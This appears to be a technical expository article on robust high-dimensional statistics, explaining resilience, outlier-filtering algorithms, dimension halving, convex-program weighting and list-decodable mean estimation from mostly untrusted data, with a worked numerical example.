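In the running example, S and S′ each contain 900,000 points and share at least 800,000 of them. Removing the most extreme ninth of a Gaussian moves its mean by 0.21, so the error is at most 0.43, apart from sampling error. S′ may contain up to 100,000 outliers, and the argument does not require identifying any of them. The argument fails at ε = 1/2, because S and S′ may then have no points in common.

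Resilience measures how accurate an estimator could be with unlimited computing time. A distribution is resilient exactly when its tails are thin in every direction. If the average kth power of the deviation from the mean is at most σ^k in every direction, r is of order σε^(1−1/k), which matches the one-dimensional lower bounds for bounded variance (k = 2) and bounded fourth moments (k = 4). For Gaussian data the overlap argument gives ε√log(1/ε), slightly worse than the Tukey median's ε, because resilience does not account for the Gaussian's symmetry. Steinhardt and colleagues proved their bound for samples of about d^1.5/ε + d/ε² points and suspected that the d^1.5 was an artefact of their proof. Still, their sample size doesn't depend on k, whereas the sample's own kth moments get close to their true values only after about d^(k/2) points.

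The overlap argument also works for other measures of distance. Suppose the data arrives in batches of k draws from a list of possible outcomes, and an adversary corrupts a fraction ε of the batches. Steinhardt and colleagues showed that one can still estimate the outcome probabilities to within order ε√(log(1/ε)/k) in total variation distance. With 100 draws per batch, the error is ten times smaller than if the adversary could corrupt draws one at a time.

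But resilience does not provide a practical algorithm. The estimator has to search through subsets of the data and check, for each one, that no large deletion moves the mean far. Along one direction, the worst deletion is the tail, which is easy to find. But the tail differs from one direction to another, and no single matrix summarises all the tails the way the covariance matrix summarises the variance in every direction.

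Bounded variance implies resilience and is easy to check. If a set has variance at most σ² in every direction, deleting a share ε of it moves the mean by at most σ√(ε/(1 − ε)), by the same arithmetic that opened this section. Steinhardt and colleagues also proved a partial converse. If a set is (r, 1/2)-resilient in Euclidean distance, some subset containing at least half of its points has variance at most 288r² in every direction, whatever the dimension. The corresponding bound for third moments must grow with the dimension.

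An algorithm that looks for low variance instead of resilience therefore loses only a constant factor in error when the corrupted fraction ε is a constant. When ε is small, it can lose more. Steinhardt and colleagues' efficient algorithm has error of order σ√ε for ε up to 1/4, and doing better than √ε with a variance test requires knowing the inliers' variance in advance.

### Heavy tails and privacy

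The same condition on the variance helps with two problems that involve no adversary. The first is data with bounded variance but heavy tails, where a few genuine distant points can make the sample mean inaccurate. Its error may reach order √(d/(βn)) with probability β, while the bound for Gaussian data is √(d/n) + √(log(1/β)/n), which is much smaller when β is one in a million. Hopkins, Li and Zhang (2020), in *Robust and Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation Made Simple, via Regret Minimization*, reduced robust and heavy-tailed estimation to the task of reweighting the points and choosing a centre so that the spread around it is small in every direction. They proved that such a centre is equivalent, up to constants, to a point that lies close to most of the data in every one-dimensional projection. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia (2020), in *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via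 Stability*, proved that any algorithm that needs only stability achieves the Gaussian bound up to a logarithmic factor, and achieves it fully if the data is first averaged in random batches. The second problem is differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can change the distribution of an algorithm's output. The same approach applies because changing one record hardly affects how central a point is. Kamath describes a 2022 algorithm by Hopkins, Kamath and Majid that moves towards a central point by random steps and needs about d records, where the earlier fast method with equally strong privacy needed about d^1.5. However, privacy depends on how far the estimate moves when records change, which a bound on its distance from μ doesn't determine. Iverson, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity*, proved that if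 an estimator is as accurate as the sample mean on clean Gaussian data, replacing a share ε of the data can move its output by at least order ε + √(εd/n), which grows with the dimension.

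## How does filtering remove the outliers that matter?

When outliers make the variance along some direction too large, filtering projects the data onto that direction, removes the points that lie far out along it, and repeats until no direction has too much variance. Each round takes one eigenvector calculation, so filtering runs in polynomial time. This let the methods in the April 2016 papers avoid the earlier tradeoff between speed and accuracy, which Kamath calls the contamination dilemma.

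### A precursor from 2009

Klivans, Long and Servedio (2009), in *Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, had already removed outliers along the top eigenvector, though for a classification problem. A halfspace classifier labels points by which side of a flat boundary they lie on. Suppose the boundary passes through the centre of a sphere and the examples cover the sphere evenly. If we flip every negative example to the opposite side of the sphere and then average all the examples, the result is perpendicular to the boundary and points toward the positive side, which is the direction the classifier needs. Corrupted examples distort this average most when they all shift it in the same direction, which also raises the variance along that direction.

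The algorithm finds the direction with the largest variance. If that variance exceeds 10·log m times the variance of clean data, where m is the number of examples, the algorithm deletes every example whose squared distance from the centre along that direction exceeds the same limit, then starts again. With a million examples, the cutoff is about 12 standard deviations, and almost no clean example lies that far out. In d dimensions, each round deletes at most 6d·log m clean examples and at least 4m·log m/d corrupted ones, so most of the deleted examples are corrupted once m is well above d². The algorithm can label all but a share a of new points correctly when the corrupted share is at most of order a²/log(d/a). The best earlier tolerance shrank roughly as d^(−1/4).

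The cutoff has to be high enough to keep nearly all the clean examples in every direction, so it also lets outliers through. In the running example, outliers 37 standard deviations from μ would stay under the variance limit and shift the average by 3.7. Diakonikolas and colleagues call a filter with this kind of cutoff "hard", and point out that its error grows with the logarithm of the dimension.

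### The filter of 2016

The filter in the 2016 paper does not try to spare every inlier. It only has to remove more outliers than inliers in each round, because the data then gets closer to the clean sample every time. For inliers with variance 1 in every direction, it runs as follows:

```
Input: corrupted points T, corrupted fraction ε

1. Discard points much farther from the rest than any inlier could be.
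2. Compute the average m and the covariance matrix of T.
3. Find the top eigenvalue Λ and its eigenvector v.
4. If Λ is at most 1 + C·ε·log(1/ε), return m and stop.
5. Give each point x the score g(x) = (v·(x − m))².
6. Remove some high-scoring points from T and go back to step 2.
```

A point's score is its squared distance from the average along v, so the average score is the variance along v, which is Λ. Step 4 relies on the certificate, which bounds the error of m as long as most of the inliers remain.

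Step 6 works because outliers cause most of the excess variance. Stability keeps the variance of the remaining inliers close to 1 along v, so if Λ is well above 1, the outliers must account for the difference. They make up only a small share of the data, so on average they must have much higher scores than the inliers. Versions of the filter differ in how they use the scores to choose points to remove.

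### Cutting where the tail is too heavy

If we know how fast the inliers' tails fall off, we can bound the number of inliers to expect beyond any given distance from m. The first removal rule is to find a distance beyond which the data contains several times that many points, and remove every point beyond it.

Diakonikolas and Kane's filter for Gaussian inliers uses the cutoff 2t + 2 + c√(ελ), where λ = Λ − 1 is the excess variance and c is a constant. Here t is any value for which more than a fraction 4e^(−t²/2) of the data lies beyond the cutoff. In a large enough clean sample, at most a fraction e^(−t²/2) lies that far out in any direction, so inliers make up less than a third of the removed points. The cutoff includes c√(ελ) because the outliers have shifted m by up to that amount.

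A suitable cutoff always exists while the variance is too high. If there were none, the data beyond a distance of order √log(1/ε) would thin out as fast as a Gaussian and add almost nothing to the variance. The closer outliers make up at most a fraction ε of the data, and each has a score of at most order log(1/ε), so together they would add at most order ε·log(1/ε). But the outliers contribute at least λ/3, which is a contradiction because λ is a large multiple of ε·log(1/ε) whenever the filter gets past step 4.

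In the running example, the 100,000 outliers at (1, 1, …, 1) pull m 10 away from μ along the diagonal. Measured from m along that line, the inliers lie about 10 away and the outliers 90 away. With the constants in the 2017 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues, any cutoff between about 32 and 90 qualifies, so one round removes every outlier and no inliers. The remaining 900,000 points have a top eigenvalue of about 1.22, which passes the test, and their average is 0.1 from μ because of sampling error.

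Filtering takes more rounds when the adversary spreads the outliers over many directions. The 2017 paper proves that the number of rounds is at most of order d, up to logarithmic factors.

### Removing points at random

If we know only that the inliers' variance is at most 1, some genuine points may lie very far out, and we have no tail bound to compare the data with. The 2017 paper therefore chooses the cutoff at random. It multiplies the largest distance from m along v by a random number Z between 0 and 1, drawn with density 2z, which favours values near 1. It then removes every point at least this far from m along v.

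With this density, the probability of removing a point at distance r is (r/r_max)², where r_max is the largest distance. This probability is proportional to the point's score, so the expected numbers of outliers and inliers removed are in the same ratio as their total scores. The algorithm filters only while the top eigenvalue is above 9, and at that level the inliers hold at most a quarter of the total score. Each round therefore removes, in expectation, at least three times as many outliers as inliers. Some fixed cutoffs must do at least as well as this average, but the algorithm can't identify them because it doesn't know which points are inliers.

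In the running example, a random cutoff always removes all the outliers, because no point lies farther out than they do. About 97% of the time, it removes no inliers. The other 3% of the time, the cutoff falls among the inliers and may remove a large share of them.

Such bad luck could in principle build up over many rounds. To bound it, Diakonikolas and Kane keep count of the difference between the current data and the clean sample, which is the number of missing inliers plus the number of outliers still present:

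1. The count starts at 2εn, because the adversary deleted εn inliers and added εn outliers.
2. Removing an inlier raises the count by one, and removing an outlier lowers it by one. Each round removes at least as many outliers as inliers on average, so the expected count never rises.
3. The count can't fall below zero. If a quantity is never negative and its expected value never rises (a supermartingale), the probability that it ever reaches three times its starting value is at most 1/3.
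4. So with probability at least 2/3 the count stays below 6εn, and the filter never loses more than 6εn inliers.

The total loss is of order ε, and the certificate still applies as long as the clean sample is stable at level 6ε. The 2017 paper gets a similar result by counting each lost inlier twice, which the three-to-one ratio allows. It shows that, with probability at least 5/6, at most 9εn inliers are lost.

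These constants are large, and the theorems hold only when ε is below some small constant. At ε = 0.1, a loss of 6εn would be 60% of the sample, so the theorem gives no guarantee in the running example, even though the filter works well there.

The filter can instead decide independently whether to remove each point, with probability proportional to its score. The randomness then averages out over many points, and the probability of failure shrinks exponentially in εn.

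The filter can also work without randomness by reducing weights instead of removing points. Each point starts with weight 1 and loses a share of its weight proportional to its score, and the highest-scoring point loses all of it. In the running example, the outliers lose all their weight in the first round and the inliers lose about 1.2% of theirs. With this method, the total of the weight lost by inliers and the weight left on outliers never rises.

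Reweighting may eliminate only one point per round, so the filter may need as many as εn rounds, or 100,000 in the example. A random cutoff usually removes many points at once. Diakonikolas and Kane also see an advantage in its variability. The expected count never rises, so if a random cutoff sometimes does much worse than expected, it must do better at other times.

### Restricting removal to the most extreme points

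Removing points in proportion to their scores works badly when the outliers lie only a little farther out than the inliers. Suppose the adversary puts all 100,000 outliers at a single point at distance 4 from μ. They shift the average by 0.4, nearly three times the minimum error of 0.14, and raise the variance in that direction to 2.34. The table compares this attack with the cruder one, ignoring sampling error.

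| | Outliers at distance 100 | Outliers at distance 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of the average | 10 | 0.4 |
| Outliers' distance from the shifted average | 90 | 3.6 |
| Outliers' contribution to the variance | 810 | 1.30 |
| Inliers' contribution to the variance | 91 | 1.04 |
| Outliers' share of the total score | 90% | 55% |
| Outliers' share of the score among the top-scoring tenth of points | 100% | 99% |

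In the second attack, a typical inlier has a much lower score than an outlier, but there are nine times as many inliers, so their ordinary spread gives them a total score almost as large as the outliers'. Removing points independently in proportion to their scores would remove about 48,000 outliers and 39,000 inliers in the first round. In the second round, the inliers would have the larger total score, so the filter would remove more inliers than outliers, even though the variance would still be about 1.7.

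Diakonikolas and Kane solve this with what they call a universal filter. It sets the score to zero for all but the εn highest-scoring points and then removes points at random or reduces their weights as before. In the second attack, about 650 inliers lie farther out than the outliers, so the top 100,000 points include about 99,350 outliers. The first round removes about 48,000 outliers and fewer than 400 inliers.

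The universal filter works for any stable sample and needs no tail bound. The proof uses stability twice. Deleting an ε fraction of a stable sample changes its variance in any direction by at most δ²/ε, and the proof assumes that the excess variance λ is at least 8δ²/ε.

1. The total score of the data is n(1 + λ). Stability implies that the inliers' average score is close to 1, so the outliers' total score is at least (2/3)λn, which is at least (16/3)δ²n/ε.
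2. There are at most εn outliers. The εn highest-scoring points therefore have at least as large a total score as the outliers do.
3. Now delete these top points from the clean sample. The sample's variance along v is within δ²/ε of 1 both before and after the deletion, so its total score falls by at most about 2δ²n/ε. The inliers among the top points therefore have at most this much score between them.
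4. This is less than half the total score of the top points, so the filter removes more outliers than inliers on average.

In principle, the tail-bound rule can also handle the second attack, because only about 0.1% of the inliers lie more than 3.5 from the shifted average, but 10% of the data does. However, the constants in the 2017 proof are too loose for the rule to detect this. With those constants, the share of data beyond the cutoff must exceed 8e^(−t²/2), after an allowance of about 1.1 for the shift, and no value of t satisfies that at ε = 0.1.

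The 2017 paper reports the same problem in practice, where a naive implementation of the 2016 filter often removed no outliers. Its version measures distances from the median along v, because outliers shift the median much less than the average. It also adjusts the tail bound by binary search until the filter discards between ε/2 and 3ε/2 of the data.

### Searching for weights with a convex program

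The 2016 paper also describes a second algorithm, which searches directly for a weighting of the points that has low variance in every direction, with the same limits on the weights as in the certificate.

Computers can search efficiently when the allowed solutions form a convex set, meaning that a blend of any two solutions is also a solution. The set of weightings with low variance is not convex, because we measure variance around the weighted average, which moves when the weights change. The set would be convex if we measured variance around μ, but μ is unknown.

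The algorithm gets around this by finding, for each bad weighting, a flat boundary (a hyperplane) that separates it from a good one. Suppose a weighting w gives variance 1 + λ along v, and let μ_w be its weighted average. For any other weighting w′, define

L(w′) = Σᵢ w′ᵢ · (v·(xᵢ − μ_w))².

The centre μ_w is now fixed, so L is a linear function of w′. By definition, L(w) = 1 + λ. Let w* be the weighting that is uniform over the surviving inliers. Its variance along v is at most 1 + δ²/ε. By the certificate, μ_w is at most order √(ελ) from μ along v, and measuring from μ_w instead of w*'s own average adds the squared distance between those two centres along v. So L(w*) is at most 1 plus terms of order δ²/ε and ελ, which is below 1 + λ when ε is small and λ is a large multiple of δ²/ε. The algorithm can therefore discard every weighting for which L is at least 1 + λ without losing w*. In the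 running example, where w weights all points equally, L(w) is 901 and L(w*) is 101.

The ellipsoid algorithm, a standard method, uses these boundaries to search for a good weighting. It keeps an ellipsoid that contains w* and tests the weighting at its centre. If that weighting has too much variance, the algorithm cuts the ellipsoid along the boundary and encloses the half containing w* in a smaller ellipsoid. It finds a good weighting after polynomially many steps.

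The coefficients of L are the squared distances that the filter uses as scores to remove points. The convex program uses them to rule out weightings. It needs only stability, with no tail bound, but it is slow. A million points require a million weights, and just storing the ellipsoid then takes about 10¹² numbers.

### Halving the dimension

Lai and colleagues use the covariance matrix differently, because the top eigenvector alone may give no information about how the outliers have shifted the average. Suppose the adversary places 5,000 outliers at each end of a line through μ, 100 away from μ, and the other 90,000 at a single point 30 away in a perpendicular direction. The first group adds 100 to the variance along its line without moving the average. The second group shifts the average by 2.7 but adds only 74 to the variance in its direction. The top eigenvector therefore points along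 the first group's line, where the average is correct.

A filter would remove the first group, compute a new top eigenvector and then find the second group. Lai and colleagues instead keep the whole top half of the eigenvectors, which must contain most of the shift. Their algorithm for Gaussian data works as follows:

1. Give each point a weight that falls off exponentially with its squared distance from the coordinate-wise median. Points much more than order √d away then have almost no influence.
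2. Compute the covariance matrix of the weighted data, and split the space into the d/2 eigenvectors with the most variance and the d/2 with the least.
3. In the low-variance half, use the weighted average as the estimate.
4. Project the original points onto the high-variance half, and repeat from step 1 in d/2 dimensions.
5. When only one dimension is left, take the median.

The average is accurate in the low-variance half because the outliers can't add much variance to every direction at once. After step 1, each outlier has a squared distance of at most order d, so the outliers add at most order εd to the variance summed over all directions. They therefore can't add much more than ε to each of d/2 directions, so the excess variance in the low-variance half is at most order ε in every direction. An excess of λ limits the shift in the average to order √(ελ), so the average in that half is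 off by at most order ε.

The algorithm repeats this log₂ d times, or about 13 times for 10,000 dimensions. The halves it sets aside are perpendicular to one another, so their squared errors add. Each level contributes order ε² to the squared error, so the total is of order ε²·log d and the error is of order ε√log d. The factor √log d is about 3 at 10,000 dimensions and 3.7 at a million, compared with 100 and 1,000 for √d. The filter avoids the √log d factor because its final average passes the variance test in every direction at once, so the certificate bounds the whole error in one step.

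When the inliers are not Gaussian but have bounded fourth moments, Lai and colleagues replace the weights in step 1 with a ball that contains slightly less than a 1 − ε fraction of the data, and discard everything outside it. In one dimension, they average the points in the shortest interval that contains nearly all the data, because the median may be far from the mean when the data is skewed.

### The theorems

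The table lists the guarantees for the mean, leaving out constant factors in the error and constant and logarithmic factors in the number of points. All the guarantees require ε to be below some constant that does not depend on d.

| Method | Inliers | Error due to corruption | Points needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension halving (2016) | Gaussian, same variance in every direction | εσ√log d | d/ε² |
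| Dimension halving (2016) | Bounded fourth moment, same variance in every direction | ε^(3/4)·σ√log d | d/ε² |
| Convex program (2016) | Gaussian, known covariance | εσ√log(1/ε) | d/ε² |
| Filter (2017) | Sub-Gaussian, known covariance | εσ√log(1/ε) | d/ε² |
| Filter with a random cutoff (2017) | Variance at most σ² in every direction | σ√ε | d/ε |

When the variance differs between directions and is unknown, the error of dimension halving for Gaussian data rises to order σ√ε·√log d. The algorithm then cannot determine whether extra variance in a direction comes from outliers or inliers.

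The 2016 filter had the same error bound as the convex program, but its analysis needed many more points than d/ε² because it required the clean sample to follow the Gaussian's tails very closely in every direction and at every distance. The 2017 paper showed that a weaker requirement is enough. If outliers raise the variance along some direction by much more than ε, then for some distance t, outliers beyond t make up roughly ε/t² of the data. The filter therefore works as long as a smaller share of inliers lies beyond t. For small t, this allows far more error in the sample's tails than before, and for large t, so few Gaussian points lie beyond t that the requirement is easy to meet. This reduced the filter's sample size to about d/ε², which is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

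In the last row of the table, the only assumption is a bound on the variance. The filter then needs about (d/ε)·log d points, or about 920,000 in the running example, to achieve an error of order σ√ε, which matches the lower bound up to a constant. The success probability in the 2017 theorem is 9/10. Steinhardt and colleagues published an algorithm with the same order of error at about the same time.

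The same approach works when the inliers are Gaussian and their covariance is unknown. The covariance matrix is an average of products of pairs of coordinates, so estimating it is a mean estimation problem in about d² dimensions. Outliers that distort the estimate raise the variance of some quadratic function of the data. We don't know in advance how large that variance should be, but for a Gaussian it depends only on the covariance, so the algorithm can start from a rough estimate of the covariance and improve it step by step. With about d²/ε² points, or ten billion in the running example, the 2016 paper's method finds a Gaussian within total variation distance of order ε·log^(3/2)(1/ε) of the true one. The first version of the method needed about d³/ε² points.

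For Gaussian data, the filter's error of εσ√log(1/ε) is slightly above the lower bound of εσ. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a refinement that closes this gap when the adversary can only add points. It filters until only a few directions have variance above 1 by more than order ε. It then uses the average in all the other directions and finds the mean in those few by brute force, which is computationally feasible because there are so few.

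## What can be learned when most of the data is bad?

Filtering works because the outliers are a minority. Once they make up half of the data, a filter cannot determine from the data alone which half to remove. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) studied the case where the good fraction α may be far below one half, partly because the same budget will often buy either a small data set that someone has checked or a large unchecked one.

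The running example still has a million points in 10,000 dimensions, but now only 100,000 of them are genuine, so α = 0.1. The genuine points are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, and the adversary chooses the other 900,000.

### Why one answer is not enough

If α = 1/2, the adversary can draw its half of the data from a copy of the genuine distribution, shifted by any distance. The data then forms two clusters of the same shape, either of which could be the genuine one, so no single estimate of the mean can have bounded error. At α = 0.1, the adversary can make nine such copies, for ten clusters in total.

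Charikar and colleagues suspected that this kind of symmetry might be the only real obstacle. Bad points that resemble the genuine ones can bias an answer only slightly, and bad points that would shift it a lot look like a separate cluster. A learner could then return one answer per cluster.

A list-decodable estimator returns at most m answers and guarantees that at least one is within a stated error of the true mean. If the data forms ten identical clusters, ten answers are enough, and a shorter list cannot guarantee this. The goal is a list whose length depends on α, the fraction of good data, but not on the number of points or dimensions.

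The idea comes from coding theory, where a decoder that cannot identify a single message may return a few candidates. Balcan, Blum and Vempala applied it to clustering in *A Discriminative Framework for Clustering via Similarity Functions* (2008). Their example is a collection of documents on baseball, American football, theoretical computer science and AI. Suppose we know that there are three clusters, and that every document is more similar to those in its own cluster than to any others. Either the two sports or the two kinds of computer science could form one cluster, and the similarities don't determine which. A short list lets a user choose between these clusterings. But Charikar and colleagues point out that the earlier list guarantees tolerated only a small adversarial share of the data, about one over the number of clusters, and that the lists could become useless in high dimensions.

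The second way to break the symmetry is to obtain a little trustworthy data. In semi-verified learning, the learner has the large untrusted data set and k points known to be genuine, where k is much smaller than n.

Each model reduces to the other. Suppose a learner has a list of m candidate means and wants to choose between two of them, a and b. In the running example, a verified point is about 100 away from μ, but its projection onto the line through a and b is within a few standard deviations of μ's projection. If a is near μ and b is not, the verified point will usually fall on a's side. Each additional verified point reduces the chance of a mistake by a constant factor, so about log m of them make all the comparisons reliable.

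Conversely, if a method needs k verified points, the learner can instead draw k points at random from the untrusted data, treat them as verified, and add the resulting answer to a list. All k are genuine with probability α^k, so about (1/α)^k attempts will probably include one in which every point is genuine. With α = 0.1 and k = 2, the chance of at least one such attempt is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300.

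### A slow method that shows what to expect

Resilience is enough to produce a list of candidate means if running time is ignored. Suppose the genuine set is resilient, meaning that any subset containing at least an α/2 fraction of its points has a mean within δ of the whole set's mean. The learner searches for sets of αn points with this property and adds one to a collection only if it shares at most α²n/2 points with each set already there.

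In the example, these are sets of 100,000 points, any two of which share at most 5,000. A million points cannot hold 2/α = 20 such sets, so the collection has fewer than 20. When no further set qualifies, the genuine set is either in the collection or shares more than 5,000 points with some member of it. In the second case, the two means are at most 2δ apart by the overlap argument for resilient sets.

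If the genuine data has variance at most σ² in every direction, then δ is at most σ√(2/α) by the earlier bound on how far deletions can move a mean. This is about 4.5σ at α = 0.1. The search takes exponential time, but it shows why errors of order σ/√α are a natural target for a fast algorithm.

### The algorithm

Charikar and colleagues state their result for any problem in which a learner minimises an average loss. Each data point i has a convex loss f_i(w), which measures how badly the parameter w fits that point. Let f̄ be the average loss under the genuine distribution and w* the parameter that minimises it. For mean estimation, f_i(w) is half the squared distance from w to the point, so w* = μ. Linear and logistic regression also have this form. The learner must know a radius r such that w* is within r of the origin.

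If the learner picked one w to minimise the total loss, a single extreme loss could drag it anywhere. The algorithm instead gives every data point its own parameter w_i and forces all the parameters into a common ellipse centred at the origin. An adversary can then influence a genuine point's parameter only by changing the shape of the ellipse. The steps are:

1. Give each point a weight c_i = 1.
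2. Choose the parameters w_i and the ellipse Y to minimise Σ c_i·f_i(w_i) + λ·tr(Y), with every w_i inside the ellipse. Here λ = √(8α)·nS/r, and S is a measure of spread defined below.
3. If tr(Y) is at most 6r²/α, stop and return the ellipse and the parameters.
4. Otherwise, try to replace each point's parameter by an average of all the points' parameters in which none has a weight above 2/(αn). Let w̃_i be the average that suits point i best, and let z_i = f_i(w̃_i) − f_i(w_i) be the resulting increase in its loss.
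5. Multiply each c_i by 1 − z_i/z_max, where z_max is the largest increase among points that still have weight, and go back to step 2.

Y is a d-by-d matrix, and a parameter w lies in the ellipse if wᵀY⁻¹w ≤ 1. The trace tr(Y) is the sum of the squares of the ellipse's half-axes. In the example, a ball of radius r has trace 10,000r², but step 3 accepts only ellipses with trace at most 60r², so at most 60 of an accepted ellipse's half-axes can be r or longer. Step 2 is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that computers can solve in polynomial time.

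S measures how much the gradients of the genuine losses deviate from the gradient of f̄. S² is the largest average squared deviation along any single direction, over all w in the allowed region. For mean estimation, the deviation is μ minus the data point, so S is the genuine points' standard deviation around μ in their widest direction. With 100,000 Gaussian points in 10,000 dimensions, S is about 1.3. S depends only on the genuine losses, so an adversary cannot change it.

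### An example of the down-weighting

Suppose that r = 1,000 and μ is 1,000 from the origin. The adversary splits its 900,000 points into 180 groups of 5,000. Each group sits at a single location, also 1,000 from the origin, and the directions from the origin to all these locations are perpendicular to one another.

The trace penalty keeps an axis short unless many points share the same location. Here λ is about 1,180, and the axis for m points at one location reaches a fraction m/(m + 2λ) of the way to them. This fraction is 98% for the genuine points and 68% for each group of 5,000, but it would be almost zero for a lone point. The 180 axes bring the trace to about 84r², above the limit of 60r², so the algorithm moves on to step 4.

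A replacement parameter in step 4 must average the parameters of at least 50,000 points. A group of 5,000 outliers can supply only a tenth of such an average, so no allowed average comes close to the group's location, and the loss of each of its points rises by about 380,000. There are enough genuine points to supply a whole average, and their losses rise by at most about 13,000 on average. The outliers then lose nearly all their weight, and the genuine points lose about 4% of theirs.

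If the adversary had instead made nine groups of 100,000, the trace would be only about 10r² and the algorithm would stop immediately. Stopping is correct here because any of the ten groups might be the genuine one. The ellipse has ten long axes, and one of them passes near μ.

### The proof

The theorem says that the returned ellipse has trace at most 6r²/α and contains a parameter w with

f̄(w) − f̄(w*) ≤ 18·S·r/√α.

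This parameter, w_avg, is the weighted average of the genuine points' parameters. The learner cannot compute it without knowing which points are genuine, but it is in the ellipse. The proof bounds two errors and then shows that the algorithm reaches a small trace without discarding too many genuine points.

To bound the optimisation error, we change the program's solution by moving every genuine point's parameter to w* and leaving the bad points' parameters alone. To make room for w*, we enlarge the ellipse from Y to Y + w*w*ᵀ, which raises the penalty by at most λr². The original solution was optimal, so this change cannot lower the objective. The bad points' losses stay the same, so the genuine points' total loss in the original solution is at most λr² higher than it would be at w*.

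**Statistical error.** Giving each point its own parameter lets that parameter fit the point's noise, so we need to bound the gain over using w_avg. Let g_i be the deviation of genuine point i's gradient. Because the losses are convex, the gain is at most an average of products g_i·(w_avg − w_i). For any w in the ellipse, (g_i·w)² is at most g_iᵀYg_i. Averaged over the genuine points, this is at most S²·tr(Y), because the variance of the deviations along each axis of the ellipse is at most S². The average gain per genuine point is therefore at most S(√tr(Y) + r). Replacing the sample's losses by f̄ adds at most 2rS.

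The trace limit keeps this bound from depending on d. In the example, it keeps √tr(Y) to at most 7.7r in any dimension, whereas √tr(Y) would be 100r if the parameters could range over the whole ball.

**Trace.** Consider the ellipse given by (2/(αn))·Σ w_j·w_jᵀ. It contains every replacement parameter w̃_i, because each one is an average in which no weight exceeds 2/(αn). Its trace is at most 2r²/α, because there are n parameters of length at most r. Since the program preferred its own solution to this one, its trace satisfies

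tr(Y) ≤ 2r²/α + (1/λ)·Σ c_i·z_i.

So if the trace is much larger than 2r²/α, the total increase in loss must be large.

**Outlier removal.** The genuine points cannot account for a large increase, because w_avg is one of the averages allowed in step 4 and the statistical bound limits how much worse w_avg fits them. When the trace exceeds 6r²/α, the genuine points' increases make up at most α/2 of the total. Each point loses weight in proportion to its increase, so at most α/2 of the weight removed comes from genuine points. The total weight starts at n, so the genuine points lose at most αn/2, half of their initial weight. Each round also reduces at least one weight to zero, so the algorithm must stop.

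Adding the errors gives at most 9√α·nSr for all the genuine points together. Dividing by their remaining weight, at least αn/2, gives 18Sr/√α.

This resembles the down-weighting version of the filter, except that a point's score is its loss when it has to share its parameter. Charikar and colleagues thought the filter's removal step looked tighter than theirs, and hoped someone would find an equally tight step for general losses.

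For mean estimation, f̄(w) − f̄(w*) is half the squared distance from w to μ, so the distance is at most 6√(Sr/√α). With r = 1,000 in the running example, this is about 390. Rerunning the algorithm with a smaller radius lowers the bound only to about 150, where it equals the radius. A random genuine point is only about 100 from μ, so the constants in the proof are too large for the theorem to be useful at this dimension. The theorem is valuable because its bound stays the same as d grows, while the distance from a random genuine point to μ grows as √d.

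### From the ellipse to a list

The learner still has to choose a single parameter from the ellipse, and one verified point is sometimes enough to do so. Suppose the loss depends on w only through the product w·x, changes no faster than that product, and the genuine data has bounded variance. The learner then chooses whichever parameter in the ellipse has the lowest loss on the verified point. With high probability its error is of order r/√α, compared with order r√d if the learner searched the whole ball. In the example, 1/√α is about 3 and √d is about 100.

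To produce a list of estimates, Charikar and colleagues require the losses to be strongly convex, meaning they curve upwards at least as fast as some fixed quadratic, as squared distance does. Then nearly all of the genuine points' individual parameters, not only their average, lie within order √(Sr/√α) of w*. This distance is much smaller than r when r is much larger than S/√α, so the learner can cluster the parameters and run the algorithm again inside each cluster with a smaller radius.

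The difficulty is to form clusters without splitting the genuine points, when the bad points may be anywhere. The tool is a padded decomposition, a random partition that usually keeps nearby points together. Let s be the distance within which the genuine parameters lie of one another:

1. Pick a whole number k at random between 2 and some maximum.
2. Pick a data point at random, and make a cluster of every remaining point within distance ks of it.
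3. Repeat step 2 with the same k until no points remain.

A new cluster touches the genuine group if its centre is within ks of a genuine point, and contains the whole group if that distance is at most (k − 1)s. It can therefore split the group only if its centre lies in the shell between these two distances. To make a split likely, the adversary would have to put many points in that shell without knowing k in advance. The number of points near the genuine group only grows from αn to n as k increases, so it cannot increase sharply at every k. At α = 0.1, choosing k up to a maximum of 20 keeps the genuine points together with probability at least 7/8. In general, the clusters are wider than s by a factor of order log(2/α).

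Since a partition may fail, the learner draws several and runs the algorithm on every cluster of each. It then assigns each point a parameter close to those obtained for that point in at least half of the partitions. Most partitions succeed, so this parameter is close to w* for nearly all genuine points. Each round halves the radius, until it is of order S/√α up to a logarithmic factor.

The learner then picks as many centres as it can, each with at least (1 − β)αn of the parameters close by, where β is the small share of genuine points that the learner is allowed to lose. The centres must be far enough apart that no parameter counts towards two of them. There can therefore be at most 1/((1 − β)α) centres, and they form the list.

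### The result for means

For data whose genuine part has variance at most σ² in every direction, with n at least d/α, the list has order 1/α entries and at least one of them is within order

σ·√(log(2/α)/α)

of μ. The radius r has disappeared from the bound. At α = 0.1, and leaving out the constant, this is about 5.5σ. The probability of failure shrinks exponentially in αn. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) shows that for Gaussian data a longer list can bring the error as low as one likes.

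When α is at least 0.51, the list can have length one, but the error bound then has a large constant because it contains a factor 1/β. Keeping the list below two entries at α = 0.51 requires β below 0.02, which makes that factor more than 50.

Bounded variance alone does not guarantee a small S, for the same reason that it does not guarantee stability. For the whole genuine sample, the best classical bound on the largest variance in any direction is of order σ²·log n. Charikar and colleagues proved that among n ≥ d draws, except with probability e^(−n/64), some subset of at least half has variance at most 24σ² around μ in every direction.

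The proof goes through the points one at a time and keeps a point only if the running total of squared deviations stays safely below a ceiling in every direction. The ceiling rises by a fixed amount with each point kept. A fresh draw passes often enough that most points stay. As with stability, the analysis can then count the genuine points that were dropped as bad.

### Comparison at α = 3/4

The theorem also applies when most of the data is good, so one can compare it with the April 2016 results. The table uses α = 3/4 and omits constants and logarithmic factors in the number of points.

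| Algorithm | Genuine data | Points needed | Error at α = 3/4 | Error as α approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension halving (April 2016) | Bounded fourth moment | d | σ√log d | shrinks as √(1 − α) |
| Filter and convex program, first version (April 2016) | Gaussian | d³ | σ | shrinks roughly as 1 − α |
| Ellipse and clustering (November 2016) | Bounded variance | d | σ | stays at order σ |

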